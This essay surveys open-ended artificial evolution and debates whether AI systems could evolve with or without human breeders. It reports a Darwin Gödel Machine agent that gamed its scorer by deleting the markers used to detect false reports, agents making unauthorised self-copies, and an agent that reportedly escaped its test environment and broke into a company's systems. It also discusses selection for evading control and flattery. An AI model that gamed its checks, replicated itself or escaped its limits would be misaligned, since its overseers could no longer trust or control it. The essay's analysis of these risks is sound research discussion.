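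Agents that could see nearby cells evolved better ways to feed and attack. They moved less, ate more and attacked less often, but killed about 75 other agents per 100 attacks.

In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) quotes the team's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that a large population is less likely to die out because of an early accident, so useful behaviour has more time to become established. This convincingly explains why larger worlds are more reliable, but it doesn't show that they are open-ended. After the agents had learned to forage on the beach, their population stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues didn't test whether new behaviour would keep appearing indefinitely.

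### Growth in Hash Chemistry

Hash Chemistry avoids one cause of stagnation by ensuring there is always something better to find. Hiroki Sayama introduced it in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018). It scores groups of particles with a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The function can therefore score a group of any size.

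Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of particle and scores lie between 0 and 1. If a group's arrangement doesn't matter, we can count the possible groups of each size. The best of $n$ random scores is on average $n/(n+1)$, so the best score is higher on average for larger groups, because there are more of them.

| Particles in the group | Possible groups | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
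| 2 | 500,500 | 0.999998 |
| 3 | About 167 million | 0.999999994 |

Single particles and groups of three both score 0.5 on average. The best larger groups score higher than the best single particles only because there are so many more of them. A population that has found the best single particle can still improve by forming pairs, then triples, and so on without limit.

This also shows how Hash Chemistry avoids the limit described in the section on information, where evolution stops after about 20 improvements if every part of a genome affects every other. A hash function creates this kind of landscape, because changing one particle gives the whole group an unrelated score. But the limit was calculated for a genome of fixed length, and in Hash Chemistry the length can increase.

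The original model needed too much computation to show this growth for long. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) removed space from the model, so any two groups could compete, and produced much greater growth. However, Horiguchi and Sayama explain that the strong selection for high scores left the population with little diversity.

Their own version puts connected patterns of cells on a grid. When they let the result of some contests depend on both patterns together, rock-paper-scissors relationships became possible and populations explored more types of pattern. Populations explored the most types when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all contests did, patterns stayed small because no pattern was consistently good enough to build on.

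In longer runs on grids up to 300 cells wide, patterns usually settled at a size of two or three cells, but new ones kept appearing. On grids at least 320 cells wide, between 50% and 70% of runs ended with a single pattern growing to fill about 65% of the grid.

This growth came mostly from larger patterns entering more contests, not from better designs. The computer chooses contestants by picking cells at random, so a pattern of 100 cells enters about 50 times as many contests as a pattern of two. On small grids, the edges cut off a growing pattern before it could benefit from its size. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including those on small grids. Once runaway growth started, average scores tended to fall as patterns grew.

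Hash Chemistry shows that an unlimited supply of higher scores can sustain growth, but it leaves out most of what makes living things interesting. A bigger pattern doesn't do anything that a smaller one couldn't, and its parts have no functions, because the score doesn't depend on what they do. Packard and colleagues also note that the fitness function comes from outside the system. It existed before the first organism, although it doesn't aim at a particular result.

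### Recurrence and undecidability

Some researchers have tried to work out mathematically what unlimited novelty requires. An isolated system with fixed rules, no randomness and a finite number of states can't produce it, because the system must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat everything that followed. A row of 10 cells that can each be on or off has $2^{10}$ states, so it must start repeating within 1,024 steps.

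*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) uses this limit to define open-endedness. It divides a system into an "organism" and an "environment". The organism counts as open-ended if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation, and does something that no isolated organism with a fixed rule would do. The paper compares three ways of changing the rule for a row of cells over time. Making the rule depend on the row's own state worked best, and was the only method whose success didn't decline as the rows got longer.

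The limit has almost no practical importance except in very small systems. *Tierra*'s memory held 60,000 instructions of five bits each, so it had $2^{300{,}000}$ possible states, or about 1 followed by 90,000 zeros. *Tierra* stalled for some reason other than running out of states.

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) links open-ended evolution to undecidability. A question is undecidable if no computer program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop.

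They point out that producing ever more complex states is too easy. A program that lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually prints every possible string, including complex ones. They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity must keep rising without large falls. They also use measures that count random strings as simple, such as sophistication, which is roughly the amount of structure in a string, ignoring its random details.

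They prove that if a system keeps adapting to its environment and shows strong open-ended evolution by these measures, no program can list the times at which it is adapted. The argument works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program could calculate the time of the $i$th adapted state from the number $i$.
2. Anyone could then describe that state using the program and $i$.
3. The program stays the same length however large $i$ becomes, so it can supply only a fixed amount of structure.
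4. For infinitely many values of $i$, the number $i$ is itself random and adds almost no structure. Apart from a constant, the sophistication of the state can then grow no faster than $\log\log i$.
5. Complexity therefore keeps falling back to a low level, which contradicts strong open-ended evolution.

The bound in step 4 grows extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2, $\log\log i$ is only about 5 when $i$ is a billion.

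A computer can run a process that nobody can predict, so the proof doesn't rule out open-ended evolution on a computer. It shows that undecidability is necessary for open-endedness under this definition, not that it is sufficient, and many undecidable systems do nothing that resembles evolution. The proof also assumes infinitely many possible states and covers only certain measures of complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that it applies to all suitable measures, but acknowledge that a known algorithm may contradict this. Their example of strong open-ended evolution, based on work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, can't run on any computer because each step requires determining which programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

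López-Díaz and colleagues simulated networks of 100 on-off switches and added features that they associate with undecidability, such as moving between several sets of rules at random. This often raised their measure of open-endedness. Moving between rule sets did best in sparse networks with regular connections and updates, but scored close to zero when both the connections and the updates were irregular. The networks have a fixed, finite number of states, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

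Whether a system can keep producing new things for as long as anyone can run it matters more to an engineer. Taylor calls this effective open-endedness. Theorems about infinite time can't explain why a system stops producing new things within a few hours.

### Why evolution stalls

Scale is the most hopeful explanation, because computers keep improving, but it has been tested very little. The largest runs by Bejjani and colleagues took about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, that is at most $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, nearly 30 million times less than the figure given earlier for training GPT-6 Astra.

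However, a larger world may help only slightly. Packard and colleagues report results from Geb, an artificial world in which creatures with neural networks compete. When Alastair Channon increased both the length of the world and the maximum number of neurons, the complexity of the most complex creatures rose only logarithmically. If a tenfold increase adds some amount of complexity, adding ten times that amount takes a ten-billion-fold increase. So increasing scale could remove the limit on complexity in principle but still be a hopeless way to evolve anything like an animal.

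Sharma suspects that fixed physics is the problem, and plans to let worlds with different physical settings reproduce according to how much complexity they sustain. I find this unconvincing as a general explanation, because life on Earth evolved under fixed physical laws. Taylor argues that those laws already allowed for wings and eyes long before any organism had them. Changing the physics may help a simple world, but a richer fixed physics could help just as much.

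That suggests the space of possible designs is too limited. In most virtual worlds, each part has one purpose. By contrast, a feather that kept an animal warm could later help it fly because it also has a shape, a weight and a resistance to air. Taylor argues that parts with several properties can lead to new ways of life, and that most computer models lack such parts. The Genesis run that stagnated with small networks also fits this explanation, though it is only one run.

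A lack of ecological interaction is a good explanation for why some systems stall. If organisms don't affect each other and their environment never changes, a population climbs to a local fitness peak and stays there. But *Tierra* had parasites, immunity and cheating, and it still stalled. Taylor concludes that interactions can keep a population exploring the designs its world already allows, without adding new kinds of design.

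The remaining explanation is that artificial organisms rarely combine into larger individuals, the way cells combined to form animals. Hash Chemistry allows larger units to form, and its growth depends on them. However, Standish reports that Ray's team got multicellular programs to persist in a later version of *Tierra* but did not get the growth in complexity it wanted. Biologists disagree about whether such transitions are a normal part of open-ended evolution or a series of accidents.

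Most of these explanations could be true together, so experiments need to change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scale | Complexity keeps rising as the same world gets larger | Complexity stops at the same level in a world 1,000 times as large |
| Fixed physics | Worlds with evolving rules continue after equally rich worlds with fixed rules have stopped | A world with fixed rules keeps producing new kinds of organism |
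| Poor space of designs | Giving parts more uses raises the plateau when nothing else changes | Researchers can write much more complex organisms that thrive in the same world, but evolution never finds them |
| Missing interaction | Evolution stops when organisms face only recorded copies of old rivals, and restarts when live rivals return | Evolution continues just as long against the recorded copies |
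| No new levels of organisation | Evolution continues only where groups can become individuals | Groups become individuals and complexity still levels off |

On present evidence, the best single explanation for why artificial evolution stops producing new things seems to be that the range of possible designs is too limited. This explains why *Tierra* stalled despite its interactions, and it's compatible with Earth's fixed physics. But no one has yet made the decisive comparison between two worlds that differ only in how many uses their parts have.

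Standish raises the possibility that most biospheres stall too and that ours is an exception. Earth's history can't rule this out because of the observation selection effect. If so, researchers might build a world as rich as Earth and still see evolution stop in nearly every run. Standish therefore suggests trying a very large number of worlds and having computers look for the few that become complex, since people couldn't inspect them all.

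## Whether AI systems can evolve, under breeders or on their own

Random errors supplied most of the new variation in *Tierra* and similar worlds, where evolution tended to level off. A language model can also supply variation, by generating possible improvements to an existing program. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal *PNAS* that this and related methods may soon lead to "evolvable AI", AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

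Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. Engineers already breed programs routinely, with good results. Whether AI systems could evolve without a breeder is much more controversial.

### Breeding programs with a language model

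Breeding with a language model works like an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, except that the model replaces random mutation:

1. A person supplies a working program and a test that scores it.
2. The computer picks earlier programs from a store and shows them to the model.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The computer runs the test and decides whether to keep the new version.

Google DeepMind announced a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. One of its tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of numbers using as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in schools uses 64, and a method from 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 and also works for complex numbers. In a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it on about 20%. Results got worse when the team made the model start from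 the same initial program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes, and also when they used only a weaker model, which made poorer suggestions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, breeds coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and correct software. Each agent can edit its own code, including the code it uses for editing, but the underlying language model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages. The system kept weaker agents as well as the best ones, and some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A version that always continued from the latest agent made much less progress. This fits the earlier evidence from POET that intermediate steps that lead to better solutions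 often don't look like improvements.

Both systems use a fixed test, whereas the test in Digital Red Queen (2026) changes every round. A language model evolves small programs that compete for control of a simulated computer's memory in a game called Core War, and each new program has to beat all the previous winners. Later winners also did better against programs written by people, which played no part in selection. Independent runs converged on similar behaviour but not similar code.

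Language models are also being used to breed scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes ERA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its quality score. ERA reached expert-level performance in labelling satellite and map data, forecasting neuron activity in vertebrates, and numerical analysis.

### Informed variation

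Random changes usually break ordinary code, but a language model has learned from a lot of code written by people which changes are likely to work. Suppose one random change in a million improves a program, while one in 20 of the model's suggestions does. Finding an improvement then takes about 20 tests on average instead of a million. In the terms used earlier, selection has to supply about 4 bits instead of 20, because the model supplies the rest.

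Blind mutation can still work if the programs are short and the computer can test enough of them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the example of AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. AutoML-Zero is better evidence than AlphaEvolve of what evolution can find unaided. AlphaEvolve's success shows that evolution is a good way to use existing knowledge, but not that a blind search would have found the same algorithms.

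Müller's team list other ways in which AI could evolve faster than organisms do. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, much as Lamarck thought animals passed on traits they acquired during their lives. Engineers can merge two models, or add a small set of trained parameters to an existing one. An agent might also copy useful code from the internet, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

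### When the score runs out

Progress can stop once programs have mastered every task, as in *Avida*, but breeding often goes wrong or slows down before then. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run software tools. One descendant got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

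*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most AI self-improvement loops level off quickly. One likely reason is that the same model often proposes the changes and judges them, so it keeps the mistakes it can't detect. AlphaEvolve avoids this by having a computer check each answer, but that works only for problems whose answers a computer can check.

Changing the test can keep selection going, as in Digital Red Queen, but it doesn't guarantee endless variety, since that paper's independent runs became more alike. The evidence so far suggests that informed variation makes breeding much more efficient, but that breeding still depends on a supply of problems for which someone can tell a better answer from a worse one.

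### Selection without a breeder

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) states that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. People copy models, the copies can differ in their parameters and training data, and people reuse some versions because of how they perform. This is correct under Lewontin's minimal definition, but dog breeds also meet these conditions, and meeting them doesn't determine which traits will spread.

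Müller's team argue that without a breeder, selection would favour systems that persist and spread, whether or not they are useful. Suppose users copy and delete two versions of an AI agent. Each month, they add 30% more copies of the more useful version and delete 25% of the existing ones, so its numbers grow by 5%. They add only 15% more copies of the less useful version, but delete only 5% because it is hard to remove, so its numbers grow by 10%. If the two start out equally common, the less useful version will be three times as common after two years, even if neither has a desire to survive.

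The team support their argument with the parasites and cheats that evolved in *Tierra*. They also point out that an unintelligent organism can manipulate an intelligent one. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

Attempts to remove such systems could make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports the team's warning that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The team conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

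### Domesticated or feral

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks raised an earlier version of this worry. He claimed that competition between companies would satisfy Lewontin's conditions and favour selfish AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can satisfy those conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations along several dimensions. In typical Darwinian evolution, copying is accurate but imperfect, most changes are small, and individuals inherit their traits from a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival systems and replace large parts of a design at once. Most importantly, they can partly foresee what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development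 to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience.

Both sides agree that variation in AI can be directed. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI evolution less Darwinian, and Müller's team think it makes AI evolution faster. These conclusions are compatible. Directed variation makes AI safer only if whoever directs it wants safe systems, so who controls copying and selection matters more than whether mutations are random.

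Müller's team object that domestication is a poor guide because breeders mostly selected animals and plants for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect human control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help them escape control. The first part of this objection is too strong, since breeders also select for tameness, as Belyaev did with foxes. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers the second part with chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its strength has no effect on whether people can delete it. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has more opportunities to prevent its deletion.

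The two sides also disagree about what counts as a breeder. Müller's team note that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Even if its developer selected it for docility, other people may select it for attracting attention or evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many people with different aims, and that medieval farmers produced crops and dogs in much the same way. In his view, if criminals breed an AI system for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' aims and not from blind evolution.

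That is a reasonable account of deliberate selection, but people can also select for traits they don't want. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand removed the weeds they could recognise, and one kind of barnyard grass evolved to look like rice. Testing AI systems could have a similar effect. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong because testers see only a system's behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures.

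Boudry had published a short version of his criticism in *PNAS*. That reply, from July 2026, quotes his main charge that the original paper "overstated" how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that testing behaviour alone carries some risk, but adds that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years. He also argues that language models aren't deceptive in the biological sense, because a moth's false markings help it survive and reproduce, while a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

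This holds for a single conversation but less clearly for a series of models. Boudry himself says that market pressure has made AI systems sycophantic. If users prefer one version because it flatters them, and the company builds the next version from it, flattery has affected what spreads. This selection is much weaker and less direct than the moth's, and the company can change course. Laboratories do try to train deception out, as Boudry says, but this only works directly on deception they can detect.

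He accepts that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, and would then be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. But Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution, because they reproduce without any source of variation. Their history therefore mostly shows that defenders can keep up with the human programmers who write new viruses, which is less reassuring about AI systems that evolve on their own.

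The two sides disagree less about what to do than about the theory. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the benefits people would lose, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Copying is not yet evolution

AI systems can already do some of the copying that an ecosystem scenario requires. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They add that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

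According to The Brighter Side of News, the original April paper said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. The two statements are consistent if "full" includes everything a population would need to continue, such as obtaining computing power and avoiding shutdown. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests these abilities separately. The models of the time passed many of the tests but could not yet do everything that independent replication would require. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is probably out of date.

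A reader commenting on Boudry's July essay points to a more recent incident, in which an agent running OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident, as the reader describes it, shows that an agent can act outside the limits its developers set, but not that natural selection has begun.

To see why, suppose an agent makes 1,000 identical copies of itself and people delete half of them. The survivors are identical to the deleted copies, so their own copies will be no harder to delete. Now suppose that one of the 1,000 has a difference that cuts its chance of deletion in each round from 50% to 25%, and that its copies inherit this difference. If all the survivors copy themselves equally often, the ratio of this type to the others grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, and it becomes the majority in the eighteenth round. If the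 copy instead survived only because it happened to be on a neglected computer, its own copies on other computers would have no advantage.

A computer normally copies a model's parameters exactly, so copying them alone produces no variation for selection to act on. But an agent also has instructions, stored notes and tools, which can change while the parameters stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents this way. An agent that copied its altered notes along with its parameters could therefore produce heritable variation.

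Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess this directly by asking "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether a system can:

- create new instances of itself
- pass on its instructions, memories, tools or code
- vary what it passes on
- come under selection, for example through rewards, popularity or evading removal
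- act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or a robot.

They cite an agent that continually revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one long run. It varies and keeps its changes, but a single agent that changes over time is learning. To evolve, it would need descendants, some of which leave more offspring than others.

The table compares several of these cases.

| Case | What does the copying | Heritable variation | What determines which variants spread |
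|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers' software | Edits to the agent's code | Mostly coding tests that people chose |
| Open-weight models | People | Further training and merging | Choices by companies and users |
| *Tierra* | The programs | Copying errors and other random changes | Competition for memory and processor time |
| One exact copy made by an agent | The agent | None | Nothing, because the variants are identical |

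### Language models that reproduce with errors

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether very small language models could meet all the conditions for evolution. Each model has a genome, a piece of text that works both as a program and as training data. The system uses this one description twice, as von Neumann's design does. Software outside the model runs the program, which trains a new model to recite the genome. What the new model recites becomes the next genome, and any mistakes in the recitation are mutations.

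The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, for a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of these 60, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 had mutations, all fatal, because nearly any change broke the program. Hintze then added text that the program ignores. A mutation there did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

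To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 with a model that copied itself badly. Every model had the same computing budget $B$. It spent $C$ on its own training and $R$ on each offspring, so the number of offspring was:

$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{B-C}{R}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $B=40$, $C=15.6$ and $R=1$, in trillions of FLOP, the first model could have 24 offspring. About 5.5% of offspring, or roughly one per model, were exact copies. The software then chose the next generation at random from all the models' offspring.

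After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations caused most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the model's settings and happened to make training work better. Nobody scored the models or chose the best ones, so this is natural selection among language models, though very small ones in a protected environment.

The results also support the claim that selection can favour persistence over usefulness. In another experiment, Hintze followed a single lineage, selecting for accurate copying that used few resources. The resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, but the model lost its attention layer, which relates different parts of a text to each other, and became a less capable language model.

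Another lineage started with a genome containing 100 facts, such as the capital of France. The first model could answer a question about each fact, but knowing the answers didn't affect reproduction. After 300 steps, mutations had changed 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. In a third lineage, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. The model played perfectly by step 107, but the computation needed for copying had doubled because a mutation made training longer and nothing selected against it.

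Selection on the wrong measure can also end evolution. When Hintze chose parents only by how quickly they could replicate, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### Whether capable models could do the same

Copying parameters takes much less computation than training a new model each time, so Hintze also tried mutating the parameters directly. Across 400 populations, surviving models improved from 50% to an average of only 57–60% on the block-catching game. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated. Twelve other populations evolved a way to switch mutation off, after which their models copied themselves perfectly and evolution stopped.

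Hintze concludes that the evolution of self-copying models may limit itself, because a model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. This could well happen in stable surroundings like those in these experiments, where the game never changed. But if people kept finding new ways to remove the copies, a lineage that had stopped changing would eventually be at a disadvantage against one that was still changing.

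The remaining experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is among the smallest available at 0.6 billion parameters. Its knowledge is far too large to fit in a genome, so the parent had to teach its child by generating text. After training on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the child could recite the genome well but kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. If the parent scored 60% where guessing would score 25%, the child would score about 37%.

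Hintze estimates that a child with about two thirds of its parent's knowledge would take 10 to 16 days to train on one chip, and that a population of 100 would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. This is impractical for a hobbyist but feasible for a large company. At ten days per child, one generation takes 1,000 days of chip time, which the 100,000 chips that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra could provide in about a quarter of an hour. The loss of knowledge is a more basic obstacle, because if every generation kept only two thirds of what the previous one knew, 13% of the original knowledge would remain after five generations.

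Copying the parameters exactly and then training the copy a little further would avoid most of this loss. The copies could inherit a collection of training texts that changes from one generation to the next. Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification and would not count it as Darwinian evolution. But Lewontin's principles don't specify how traits are inherited, so the copies could still undergo natural selection if the differences between them affected how many copies each one left. People already do something similar with open-weight models, although they make the copies themselves and choose which versions to keep. Hintze did not test this method and knows of no experiment in which training texts were inherited, mutated and selected.
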